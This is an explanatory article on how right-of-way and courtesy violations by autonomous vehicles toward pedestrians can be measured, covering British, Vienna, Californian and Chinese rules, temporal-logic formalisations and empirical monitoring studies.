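# Measuring Right-of-Way and Courtesy Violations by Autonomous Vehicles

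## What does a car owe a person at a crossing, and why put a number on it?

Right of way is the priority one road user has over another for a stretch of road at a given time; the other must give way. Traffic law assigns most of it, and drivers learn the rest through custom. An autonomous vehicle has no driver, so its developers must build in both the rules and the customs, then check whether the vehicle follows them. They can check this with a violation index, a number for whether, how often or how badly a vehicle breached a rule or norm.

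Much of the work on such indices concerns vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them. *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) reports that traffic in the United Kingdom killed 405 pedestrians in 2023 and seriously injured more than 6,000, and that 39% of the serious injuries happened at a junction.

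### Duty, guidance and courtesy

At a British zebra crossing, a striped crossing with no traffic lights, drivers "should" give way to a pedestrian waiting on the pavement and "MUST" give way once the pedestrian has stepped onto the stripes. In *The Highway Code*, the official rules of the road for England, Scotland and Wales, "MUST" marks a legal duty, and a driver who breaks it commits a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" rule, which is guidance, does not by itself lead to prosecution, but lawyers can use the lapse in court to establish liability.

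The duty comes from *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, which defines when it begins almost precisely enough to program as written. A pedestrian on the carriageway within the limits of the crossing has precedence over a vehicle if she was there before any part of the vehicle entered those limits.

A pedestrian standing between two parked cars, far from any crossing or junction, has waited a full minute for a gap. Apart from a general appeal to be considerate, the priority rules don't require drivers to stop for her. A driver who stops anyway is being courteous, and traffic depends a good deal on such acts. In *Autonomous Vehicle Interactions with Other Road Users*, Heymann and Degani point out that even when everyone obeys the rules, a stream of vehicles with right of way can block another road user for a long time. People get out of these situations through informal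 conventions and what the paper calls "acts of fairness". The conventions vary by country. In some countries drivers yield even to inconsiderate pedestrians, and in others pedestrians wait for the cars. Social compliance means driving in the way other road users expect, including courtesies that no law requires.

A courteous gesture can also conflict with guidance. Under the Code's Rule 195, *Zebra and parallel crossings*, drivers should not wave pedestrians across, because another vehicle may be approaching.

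Road users do not distinguish very well between legal right of way and courtesy. Some British side roads have "simple" zebra crossings, also known as courtesy crossings, which have painted stripes but no yellow beacons and impose no legal duty to stop. Poulter and colleagues showed 289 drivers photographs of side roads with and without the stripes and asked who had right of way, on a scale from 1 (definitely the driver) to 6 (definitely the pedestrian). The average rose from 3.67 without stripes to 5.46 with them. Judgements of still images, each shown for a second and a half, are decent evidence of what people believe but weak evidence of how they drive. An index that counted only breaches of statute would not count a car that drove past a pedestrian waiting at such a crossing, although most onlookers would think the car had taken the pedestrian's turn.

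### The same duty in four texts

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a Vienna treaty, is the nearest thing to a common international rule. Its parties must make their national rules conform to it in substance. At a crossing without signals, Article 21 requires drivers to approach at a speed "low enough not to endanger pedestrians using, or about to use, it" and to stop "if necessary", so a driver who endangers nobody need not stop. Article 7 also requires drivers to take extra care towards the most vulnerable road users. Article 20 requires pedestrians to consider the distance and speed of approaching vehicles before stepping out.

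People have long wondered how a driver should recognise someone "about to use" a crossing, as the Vienna Convention phrases it. In 2002 the International Federation of Pedestrians proposed, in *Regulation of Pedestrian Priority at Pedestrian Crossings in the Vienna Convention*, that walking towards a crossing or standing at the kerb facing it should count as showing the intention to cross, but the treaty kept its old wording.

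British guidance moved in the direction the Federation wanted. Under Rule H2, in effect since 29 January 2022 according to *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a driver turning at a junction should give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross" the road the driver is entering or leaving. The earlier Rule 170, which Schwammberger and Alves quoted in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), gave priority only to people who had "started to cross". Turning in front of a waiting pedestrian was therefore within the guidance on priority until the revision, so any index of compliance with British rules needs to state the date of the rules it uses.

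At zebra crossings, the legal duty still begins only when the pedestrian is on the stripes. Rule 19 of the Code, *Zebra crossings*, includes a reminder to pedestrians that traffic does not have to stop until someone has moved onto the crossing. Guidance favours a pedestrian who is waiting, but she has to step in front of traffic to gain the legal right of way.

Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, a driver "shall yield the right-of-way" to a pedestrian crossing within a marked crosswalk, or within an unmarked one at an intersection. Unmarked crosswalks have no paint, so a vehicle that relies on paint to detect crosswalks can miss them. The same section forbids pedestrians to leave the kerb suddenly and walk or run into the path of a vehicle so close that it is "an immediate hazard". But a pedestrian's mistake does not release the driver from the duty to exercise due care for the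 pedestrian's safety. An index that can blame only one party would therefore misrecord cases where both are at fault.

Article 47 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law (*中华人民共和国道路交通安全法*, Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2003, last amended in 2021) requires a motor vehicle to slow down when it comes to a crosswalk, and to stop and let pedestrians pass if they are crossing. On a road without signals, it must also give way to people crossing where there is no crosswalk. The duty to stop for pedestrians on a crosswalk is stricter than the Vienna treaty's duty to stop if necessary and California's duty to yield.

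Engineers call the condition that brings a rule into force its trigger. The four texts differ in their triggers (a person on the crossing, about to use it, or waiting beside it) and in what the driver must then do. A programmer has to settle both before anyone can measure violations, and vague words and exceptions make that harder.

### Wronged without being hit

Collision counts miss many right-of-way violations because avoiding a collision is a joint effort, and when the driver fails to yield, the pedestrian usually gets out of the way. Suppose a pedestrian is two steps onto the crosswalk, sees that a car is not slowing, and jumps back. Nobody is hurt and no accident is recorded, but the driver has still violated her right of way.

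Lawmakers and police treat this as a wrong in its own right, even when there is no contact. According to Akita Prefectural Police's leaflet *歩行者を守りましょう* ("Let's protect pedestrians"), a driver in Japan commits a violation by failing to stop for someone trying to use a crosswalk and so making that person halt. Similarly, under Britain's Rule H3, drivers should not turn at a junction if doing so would make a cyclist who is going straight ahead "stop or swerve". The *Convention on Road Traffic* defines giving way more generally, as refraining from any manoeuvre that might compel the drivers of other vehicles to change direction or speed abruptly. Because that definition is limited to drivers, it does not cover the woman who jumped back, though it would otherwise fit her case.

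Drivers often deny pedestrians this priority. Poulter and colleagues cite an observational study of London junctions in which 31% of drivers turning into a side road complied with Rule H2. In another study they cite, pedestrians were five times as likely to have to yield to drivers turning into a side road as to drivers turning out of one. Very few of the pedestrians whom the other 69% of drivers in the London study failed to let pass can have ended up in the casualty figures, so a crash count would miss nearly all of these violations.

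A collision also does not always mean that the vehicle failed to yield, since someone may leap from the kerb too late for any vehicle to stop.

### What the number is for

A human driver who cuts off a pedestrian answers to a police officer or a court, who examines that one case afterward. An autonomous vehicle's software has to be judged in the same way across many cases, often in advance.

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose behaviour someone is planning or judging. Its driving policy is the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's actions from what it perceives. Those actions produce a trajectory, which is a plan or record of the vehicle's position and speed at each moment. A violation index is a number computed from the ego vehicle's trajectory and the movements of the people around it.

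Developers can use that number to train a policy by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The policy drives many times in simulation, receiving a reward score for what the developers want, such as progress along the route, and a cost score for what they do not want. Training shifts the policy towards more reward and less cost. A measure of failing to yield can serve as the cost, but it should increase with the severity of the failure. If arriving a tenth of a second too early has the same cost as driving straight at someone, the cost does not show which changes would improve the policy.

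The index can also limit what the car does while driving. The planning software generates several candidate trajectories and discards those on which the index would exceed some threshold. The software has to predict the pedestrian's next steps, so the index is only as accurate as that prediction.

An examiner can also compute the index afterwards, from recorded trajectories, and use it as a grade. This is easier because the examiner already knows what happened. The examiner needs a denominator too, the number of yielding opportunities (occasions on which the vehicle had a duty to give way), because a car that fails to yield at ten of twenty opportunities is very different from one that fails at ten of ten thousand.

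Lawmakers are also increasingly specifying who is responsible for the driving being graded. In Britain, a person using a vehicle that the government lists as self-driving is not responsible for how it drives while it is validly driving itself. In August 2026, China's legislature gave a first reading to a revision of the traffic law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles (Yang, *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles*, 2026). The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for dealing with violations that occur while the autonomous function is on, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

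### Three cars and one pedestrian

A car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 25 m from a crosswalk without signals. A pedestrian is already on the crosswalk, coming from the far side of the road at 1.4 m/s. She will enter the car's path, a strip about 3 m wide, 2.0 s from now and leave it about 4.1 s from now. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the crosswalk as a line and the car as its front bumper. Here are three ways the car could drive the next few seconds.

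| Car | What it does | When it reaches the crosswalk | Where the pedestrian is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps its speed | 2.5 s | 0.7 m inside the car's path |
| B | Brakes at about 2.2 m/s² and stops 2 m short | Not at all; it comes to rest at about 4.6 s | Clear of the path since 4.1 s |
| C | Slows and rolls over the line | 4.5 s | Clear of the path by about 0.4 s |

Car A will hit her unless she reacts. Suppose she stops abruptly at the edge of its path and the car goes by. There is no collision, but car A is still in the wrong under all four texts, because she was on the crosswalk well before the car and, as car B shows, ordinary braking would have been enough.

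The case would be harder to judge if she had stepped off the near kerb when the car was only 10 m away. Even if it reacted instantly, the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to stop before the line, more than twice as hard as car B did. At that distance, the car might count as an "immediate hazard" under California law.

Car B seems to do nothing wrong, but it may not feel that way to the pedestrian. When she enters its path, the car is about 9 m away and still moving at 5.7 m/s, and she has to trust that it will keep slowing. It stops completely only after she has left its path.

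Car C is the hard case. If it brakes evenly, at about 2.0 m/s², it crosses the line at roughly 1.1 m/s, slower than she walks. For most of the encounter she could hardly tell it from car B, because the two cars' positions would differ by less than half a metre as she enters the path. As she steps clear, car B is about 2.3 m from the line and car C about 0.6 m.

Car C violated Article 47 of the Chinese law, because the pedestrian was on the crosswalk and it never stopped. Under the Vienna treaty it probably did nothing wrong, provided that its speed did not endanger her, because stopping proved unnecessary. On a British zebra crossing she has precedence while she is within its limits, and at 4.5 s she may still be a step from the kerb, but the regulation does not specify how long a vehicle must wait once she is out of its way. Heymann and Degani take the strict view that a vehicle must wait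 until the pedestrian reaches the other side. If she hurried her last two steps because the car was closing in on her, she gave something up, and none of the four texts quantifies that loss.

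## Why is it hard to write traffic law as a formula?

Before a program can check whether car C gave way, someone has to restate the duty as a formula, which combines conditions a computer can test and is true or false for any drive. The formula is built from predicates, statements about the traffic scene that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is past the give-way line". Rules about giving way are rarely as easy to convert as a speed limit, which already compares two numbers.

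### Words without numbers

The German road traffic regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, or StVO) require a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" behind the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if that vehicle stops suddenly. The distance needed depends on the driver's reaction time, the brakes of both vehicles and the road surface, but this rule gives no figures for these.

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) went through the German rules for dual carriageways and repeatedly found terms that the law didn't define numerically. For example, a driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. A court had set this difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and they used it for cars too because they had no other figure. German law also forbids passing on the right except in dense traffic, without specifying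 a density. They chose eight or more vehicles within 20 m, so passing on the right becomes legal when an eighth vehicle comes within that distance.

These were the easier rules. Esterle and colleagues excluded every rule involving pedestrians or cyclists and left the general right-of-way rule for later work.

### Reading another person's intention

The Vienna Convention's duty towards people "about to use" a crossing depends on what a pedestrian intends to do. Sensors can only measure things like her position, speed and direction, so a programmer has to choose something measurable to stand in for her intention.

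Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, an early version of their study of Chinese traffic rules, chose her heading. They divided the crosswalk at a junction into squares as wide as a lane. As the car's front enters one of these squares, the car impedes a pedestrian if

(she is in the same square) ∨ (she is in the next square ∧ she is heading towards the car's square),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Try this on the three cars, with squares about as wide as the car's path. Car A, which never slowed, commits a violation if the pedestrian walks on. But if she jumps back in time, she is outside its square and, assuming the software takes her heading from her movement, heading away from it. The formula then records nothing. Car C passes as well, because she has just left its path, although Article 47 required it to stop.

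Which clauses apply can also depend on the intended manoeuvre. A car drifting over a lane line, for example, may be changing lanes or starting to overtake. The 2022 monitor took the intended manoeuvre from the driving software. For human drivers in recordings, it inferred a decision to change lanes from a sideways speed above 0.25 m/s. The final version, *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), used only what a vehicle had done. This gives a regulator better evidence but gives the car less warning of an impending violation.

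### Missing exceptions, conflicting clauses and borders

A Dutch driver who carefully passes a red light to get an injured person to hospital may have a defence, because a general principle of criminal law excuses a breach that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. This exception isn't in the red-light rule itself, so a programmer who copies the rule faithfully will leave it out, and nobody can list in advance every emergency that might justify a breach.

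Some clauses contradict each other. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO does not identify this "zipper merge" as an exception to right of way. A driver in the ending lane may not force the merge if the other driver refuses, and when the two collide, they often share the blame.

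Traffic law also differs between jurisdictions. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning for Automated Driving* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) gives the example of turning right on a red light, which is legal in most American states and illegal in some countries. The same formula may also need different numbers in different places. For the zipper merge, Esterle and colleagues treated a lane as ending 55 m before its end in a German recording but 20 m before it in a Chinese one, because the German lane narrows much earlier.

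They also applied their German rules to both recordings. Drivers kept too little distance about 8% of the time in the German recording and 4% in the Chinese one. Drivers in the Chinese recording overtook without the required speed advantage much more often, and the team could not tell whether the law, local custom or the traffic explained the difference. Whatever the cause, a violation rate for Chinese drivers under German rules is hard to interpret.

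### Prakken's argument

In 2017 Prakken examined what Dutch traffic law would require of an autonomous vehicle. Manas and Paschke later drew on this analysis in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023). Designers could build the vehicle so that it cannot behave unlawfully, enable it to reason about the law, or train it on many examples. Prakken argued that all three approaches need a formal version of the law, even if the vehicle never consults it while driving. This is because a single rule seldom settles a case. For example, whether a driver must keep right depends on whether there is a traffic jam and whether a police officer is waving traffic to the left. Anyone checking the design therefore has to reason with the whole set of rules and the priorities among them.

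Legislators make most traffic rules concrete because the rules have to coordinate strangers moving at speed, so Prakken did not consider traffic law especially vague. The Dutch texts contain only a few truly open norms, mainly a ban on causing danger or obstructing traffic. But that ban is also an implicit exception to the specific rules, since a driver must not do what they permit if it would be dangerous. Logic can represent this priority, but it cannot identify danger or cases that need an exception nobody foresaw. Prakken also thought court decisions would not fill the gap, because the Dutch ones depend on the details of each accident and are too few and too inconsistent to guide a vehicle.

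Prakken proposed giving vehicles a way of driving that complies with "as far right as possible", rather than the phrase's full meaning. Government, industry and perhaps insurers could agree on one such way as a standard.

This helps a planner more than an examiner. A planner can often leave a margin wide enough to stay lawful on any reasonable reading of the rule, although too much caution can also be a problem. Californian police once stopped a Google car that was holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. An examiner has to say where the violation begins, and one who uses the planner's wide margin will count drivers who did nothing wrong as violators.

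### Letting exceptions override rules

Defeasible deontic logic deals with the part of the problem that Prakken thought logic could handle. Deontic logic is the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In its defeasible form, a rule holds by default but gives way to a stronger one. Three Dutch rules, somewhat simplified, show how it works:

- R1: driving on a public road ⇒ obligation to keep right
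- R2: driving in a traffic jam on a motorway ⇒ no obligation to keep right
- R3: an authorised officer signals the driver to do X ⇒ obligation to do X

R3 outranks the other two, and R2 outranks R1. On an open road only R1 applies, so the driver must keep right. In a traffic jam R2 also applies and overrides R1. If an officer then waves the driver into the left lane, R3 applies and the driver must go there. The programmer can add an exception without rewriting R1 by adding a rule and specifying which rules it outranks.

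*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in this logic. Bhuiyan tested in simulation whether the system could tell when it was safe to overtake, and had domain experts interpret the simulations. Manas and Paschke object that such encodings cover only written norms and miss what drivers learn from experience and local tradition.

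Manas and Paschke themselves attach exceptions to a base rule in layers. Their base rule for a red light requires the car to stop before the line. A further layer allows for an ambulance or other priority vehicle coming up behind:

Traffic law is hard to write as a formula partly because each rule must include its exceptions. For example, a car at a red light must stop before the line, but it may cross the line if a priority vehicle is behind it. A formula for this rule has to cover both cases: (at a junction ∧ light is red) ⇒ (line is ahead ∧ car is stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle is behind ∧ car crosses the line).

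Manas and Paschke count it as a violation if the car stays put and blocks the ambulance, but that car satisfies their formula because it is stopped with the line ahead. The "or" only permits the car to cross the line, when they meant to require it. Deontic logic has separate symbols for permission and duty, but here the programmer would have to add the duty by hand.

The predicates also cause problems. The software treats the line as "ahead" only if it is within 1 m, so a car that stops 1.5 m away breaks the rule. The formula is precise only because someone chose that threshold when defining "ahead".

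Manas and Paschke tested only two exceptions, each with one scenario that respected the exception and one that did not. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they concede may be too slow for monitoring on the road.

### Ninety-three clauses of Chinese law

Most such projects formalise a handful of rules. Yu and colleagues set out to break down all the driving rules in China's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Road Traffic Safety Law*. Its chapter on traffic has 49 articles, of which 25 concern driving motor vehicles. The 2022 version divides these into more than 90 clauses, and in 2024 Yu and colleagues put the number at 93. They list 23 on speed, 7 on distance, 33 on manoeuvres and 18 on right of way. The main text does not classify the other 12.

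For each clause, the monitor first checks whether the clause applies (the trigger) and, if it does, whether the vehicle has broken it (the judgement). The monitor can also reuse simpler checks inside more complicated ones, since overtaking involves two lane changes and each lane change involves some time on the lane line.

Yu and colleagues rated how hard each clause was to formalise, based on how narrow a situation it covers, how many elementary predicates the judgement needs and how many thresholds the law leaves undefined. Nearly all the clauses that needed five or more predicates concerned manoeuvres or right of way. A speed clause compares the car's speed with a limit, while a right-of-way clause also involves another road user, that person's path and priority, and some test of whether the car got in the way.

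### Taking the missing numbers from drivers

For the undefined thresholds, Yu and colleagues turned to drone recordings of Chinese traffic. Several of the numbers changed between the two versions.

| What the regulation says | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Do not drive on the lane line | At most 6 s | At most 6 s |
| Do not impede others when changing lanes: vehicle ahead | More than 2.3 s to collision | More than 1.8 s to collision |
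| Do not impede others when changing lanes: vehicle behind in the new lane | Gap of more than 14 m, and more than 2.3 s to collision | Gap depends on the difference in speed |
| Do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | No time threshold | More than 3.4 s between arrivals |

The 6 s limit is based on how long drivers spend on the line when changing lanes. In the final version, 99% of 1,753 complete lane changes took 6 s or less.

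The limit for the vehicle ahead uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A driver who needs three seconds to cross the line but would hit the car ahead in two has too little time. The team compared each driver's time to collision at the start of the manoeuvre with the time spent on the line. On the fitted curve, the two times were equal at 2.3 s in the first version and 1.8 s in the second.

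For the 14 m gap, the team looked at how drivers reacted when another car moved into their lane ahead of them. Most cut-ins happened at 14 to 20 m, and in that range more than half of the following drivers who slowed did so by less than 0.35 m/s². The team interpreted such mild braking as caution and concluded that a 14 m gap did not obstruct anyone.

The 2024 version replaced this with two principles, "No Crashes" and "No Changes". Under "No Changes", a vehicle must not make another one alter its behaviour. The following vehicle counts as disturbed if it brakes harder than 0.7 m/s² or leaves the band within which vehicles normally wander in their lane. For most speeds, the required gap in metres is now

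*d* = 13.6 − 3.4 Δ*v*,

where Δ*v* is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. At equal speeds this gives 13.6 m, almost the old figure. But suppose a car moves over 15 m ahead of a vehicle that is 5 m/s faster. In 2022 this was lawful, because the gap exceeded 14 m and the time to collision was 3 s. Under the 2024 formula, the car needs 30.6 m and is well short. The clause is the same and the manoeuvre is the same.

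No threshold cleanly separated disturbed drivers from undisturbed ones. On the lane changes used for fitting, the chosen threshold produced 160 false alarms and 8 misses by the team's own criteria. In 341 left turns where the turning vehicle went first, the 3.4 s threshold produced 9 false alarms and 42 misses. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor for government use should above all avoid false accusations. The left-turn threshold fits that aim much better than the lane-change threshold.

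### What the monitor found

The team then ran the monitor on every vehicle in about five hours of recordings from four highways and sixteen hours from four city junctions.

| Rule | Source of the threshold | Cases checked | In violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway speed limits | The regulation | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Highway following distance | The regulation | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Traffic lights | The regulation | 12,994 | 9.9% |
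| Changing lanes without impeding others | Recorded driving | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Not staying on the lane line | Recorded driving | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Turning left without interfering | Recorded driving | 5,467 | 1.9% |

Congestion on the highways explains the first two rates, which otherwise look absurd. One vehicle in the table's first row was driving at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 100 km/h, and was 19.7 m behind the next vehicle where the regulation required at least 50 m. Hardly anyone could have complied in slow traffic, so the problem is again a missing exception. In 2022 Yu and colleagues had suggested adding a module that would cancel some violations based on the surrounding conditions.

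The team also installed the final monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations at a test site in Shandong. The monitor detected all three, with a computing time of about 1.3 milliseconds, so processing speed need not be an obstacle.

### Is common driving lawful driving?

When a threshold is based on common behaviour, common behaviour is legal by definition. Yu and colleagues chose 6 s because 99% of complete lane changes took no longer, so 99% of them were certain to pass their monitor. The monitor therefore could not have shown that drivers in general stay on the line too long, and the low violation rates in the lower half of the table are weaker evidence about Chinese drivers than they seem.

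The "No Changes" principle partly avoids this problem because it is based on what happened to the other driver. It still depends on habit, though, since drivers who are used to people cutting in may no longer brake for it. The team also discarded cases in which the following vehicle was already braking hard when the lane change began, and some of those drivers may have anticipated the lane change and made room.

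Most turning drivers in the London study did not comply with Rule H2, so under a threshold fitted to the majority, driving past a pedestrian waiting to cross would count as normal and therefore lawful. Checking for changes in the pedestrian's behaviour would also miss the violation, because someone who stays on the kerb does not change course.

In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues defend the use of driving data because drivers and courts judge what is reasonable by what people normally do. They note that other researchers allow a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match real enforcement. German drivers have a rule of thumb that the safe distance in metres is half the speedometer reading, and researchers have used it alongside court rulings to put a number on "sufficient" distance.

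Yu and colleagues also argue from fairness that it is hard to persuade people to accept a penalty for driving as most others do. Theoretical models of safe distance are much stricter than actual traffic. Most of the 767 lane changes in their filtered data failed the lengthwise distance test of one such model, but only 33 clearly disturbed the vehicle behind.

This defence is good but limited, because a court that consults ordinary practice can also reject it. According to Prakken, Dutch civil courts hold drivers to the standard of a perfect driver when two motor vehicles collide, and they expect motorists to anticipate the mistakes of cyclists and pedestrians. Lawmakers can also depart from practice, as they did with Rule H2, which could not have been derived from data on drivers who fail to stop.

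Ordinary driving practice is a reasonable guide to what "impede" means between two motorists, since each may be in the other's position tomorrow. It is a much worse guide when a motorist meets a pedestrian, because the data partly reflects the habits of motorists, who can force their way through. Yu and colleagues want government agencies and other interested parties to help set the final thresholds.

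### Translation by language models

Formalising rules by hand is slow and requires people who understand both law and logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used language models to write first drafts of the formulas in a logic that can express time limits. They assembled 50 rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, each with a correct formula. They gave the model instructions, a list of permitted symbols and predicates, and two examples worked out step by step, then ran each translation five times and kept the most common answer.

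With the worked steps, GPT-4 got 72.9% of the rules right, which would be 35 out of 48. Without them, it got 43.8%. GPT-3.5 got 66.7% with the steps, three open models got between 23% and 50%, and an earlier translation tool got 29%. The version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the kinds of error are more instructive than the scores, which are a poor guide to what current models can do.

GPT-4 made no grammatical mistakes. Its most common error was choosing the wrong logical connective, followed by choosing the wrong predicate. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads" and requires drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists. The "and" in that opening phrase has to become a logical "or", which only the GPT models translated correctly. If a model writes "and", the rule applies only to a car that is at a roundabout and a crossroads at once. The formula is still grammatical, but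 its condition is almost never met, so a monitor that used it would report nearly perfect compliance. Errors like this are a good reason to have a person review each translation, as Manas and colleagues intend.

The test also left out much of the difficulty with vague words, because the team replaced some of them before giving the rules to the models. For example, the StVO requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle. The team suggests rewriting this as a speed below the maximum limit, which is wrong on an icy bend, where a driver can lose control well below the limit.

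The 2025 survey describes a more recent system that looks up the traffic laws for the current scene and uses a language model to interpret them for the planner, with an explanation in plain words. To drive in another country, the vehicle would in principle need only a different set of laws. But Manas and colleagues warn that a model may invent rules, misread exceptions or contradict itself, and they give no accuracy figures for the system. As a safer alternative, they point to tools that let legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English, which software converts to logic in a fixed, predictable way, though the experts still have to decide how much distance is "sufficient".

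## How does temporal logic turn a give-way rule into a degree of violation?

Schwammberger and Alves wrote the old Rule 170 of the Highway Code, on giving way to pedestrians who have started to cross, as a formula. In shortened form it reads

□ (watch ∧ cross → give way).

The arrow means "if ... then" and the box means "always". The formula requires that, at every moment, if the car is watching the junction and another road user is crossing it, the car gives way.

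The formula is written in linear temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to "and", "or" and "not". A program checks the formula against a trace, a list of which predicates are true at each time step. "Always" requires a statement to be true at every step from now on, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to be true at one step or more. Rule 171, on stop signs, also needs "until". In "stopped until there is a safe gap", the car must stay stopped until the step when a gap opens, and a gap must eventually open. If no gap appears, a car that keeps waiting violates the formula even though it obeys the law.

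The formula for Rule 170 specifies when the duty applies but not what the car must do, because "give way" is a single undefined predicate. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) went further and drew the rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with a clock. The car may move from "at the junction" to "on the junction" only if no collision threatens, no pedestrian is ahead and there is a safe gap. They did not specify the size of the gap, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

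### Adding clock time

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last. A programmer can use it to require a car to stop before entering a junction, but not to stop for three seconds. Metric temporal logic adds durations by attaching a time interval to each operator. The usual operators are G ("globally"), which means "always", and F ("future"), which means "eventually". For example, F[0, 1 s](the pedestrian is in the car's path) is true if she is in the path at any moment in the next second.

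Intervals can also express excuses. A driver must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but a car that cuts in can leave too little distance through no fault of the driver behind. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger et al., 2020) therefore suspends the duty for a set time after a cut-in begins, so that the driver can restore the distance. A similar interval could excuse a car when a pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop.

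### Ranking vehicles by their signs

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) applies metric temporal logic to right of way at German intersections. It assigns each traffic sign a priority value for each direction a vehicle might take.

| Sign facing the vehicle | Turning left | Going straight | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
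| No sign, or "priority to the right" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow at a red light | – | – | 0 |

The vehicle with the higher value has priority. For example, a car going straight on a priority road (5) has priority over one facing a give-way sign (2). If the values are equal, the vehicle coming from the right goes first. Where the priority road bends left, an extra sign gives vehicles turning left the value 5, and the software uses that more specific sign instead of the general one. A separate rule covers drivers turning left across oncoming traffic.

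A car with lower priority may enter the intersection as long as it does not endanger the other vehicle. Maierhofer and colleagues defined endangerment with three tests. The car must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 m. It must not be in the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will arrive there within a second. After the other vehicle leaves that area, the car must wait half a second before entering.

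They tested the rules on recordings from two German intersections with priority signs, on simulated traffic and on hand-built scenes. The recordings and simulations together covered more than 2,000 road users. In the recordings, almost all drivers obeyed the priority and left-turn rules. About 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule, which requires a vehicle to stop for three seconds within a metre of the line. Most of the others rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. In the simulations, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

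This is decent evidence that the formulas work on real traffic, since a badly wrong priority table would have produced many false violations. It is weaker evidence that they would catch actual failures to give way, because the recordings contained so few.

### Formulas for pedestrians

Maierhofer and colleagues excluded crossings and left pedestrians and cyclists for future work, so their formulas don't cover the woman on the crosswalk. If we applied the half-second wait to her anyway, car C would fail, because it enters about 0.4 s after she has left its path.

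An earlier study had already written a rule for crosswalks. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, took the Vienna Convention's duty towards people using or about to use a crossing and turned it into

□ ¬(on a crosswalk ∧ in front of a pedestrian),

where ¬ means "not". The car must never be on a crosswalk and in front of a pedestrian at the same time. Car A breaks this rule even if she stops at the edge of its path, a case that the formula of Yu and colleagues can miss. Cars B and C satisfy it. The rule has no predicate for her intention, so it also forbids driving past someone who is standing at the crosswalk and chatting.

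Esterle and colleagues' second rule to protect pedestrians bans overtaking a vehicle at a crosswalk. A vehicle breaks the rule if it starts behind another vehicle, moves to its left, and is then in front of it and on the crosswalk. The original article concerns overtaking vehicles that have slowed or stopped for the crosswalk, but Esterle and colleagues banned overtaking any vehicle there, which is stricter and easier to check.

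A car can complete a forbidden sequence of moves even if each of its plans passes the check, because the planner makes a new plan every moment. Once the car has moved left, its next plan no longer starts behind the other vehicle, so that plan doesn't contain the full sequence and passes. Esterle and colleagues noticed this problem with a similar rule on overtaking and suggested including past states in the check.

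They also counted the manoeuvre sequences a program would have to check. In a two-lane scene with a crosswalk and one other road user, a four-second plan in one-second steps gave 139 possible sequences, of which 83 were legal. Half-second steps gave 75,441 possible sequences. Checking them all would take half an hour at about 24 milliseconds each, although many were near-duplicates that a better search could remove.

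*Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) uses a stricter crosswalk rule:

□ (pedestrian on the crosswalk → car not on the crosswalk) ∧ ◇ (car in the target zone).

Without "eventually", a parked car would satisfy the formula forever. Car C violates this rule if it crosses the line while the pedestrian is still a step from the kerb. The planner in that study could also allow some risk of a violation. With the penalty for hitting a pedestrian set at 8, the simulated car stopped closer to the crosswalk as the permitted risk rose from 0.1 to 5, and it hit the pedestrian when the permitted risk was 10.

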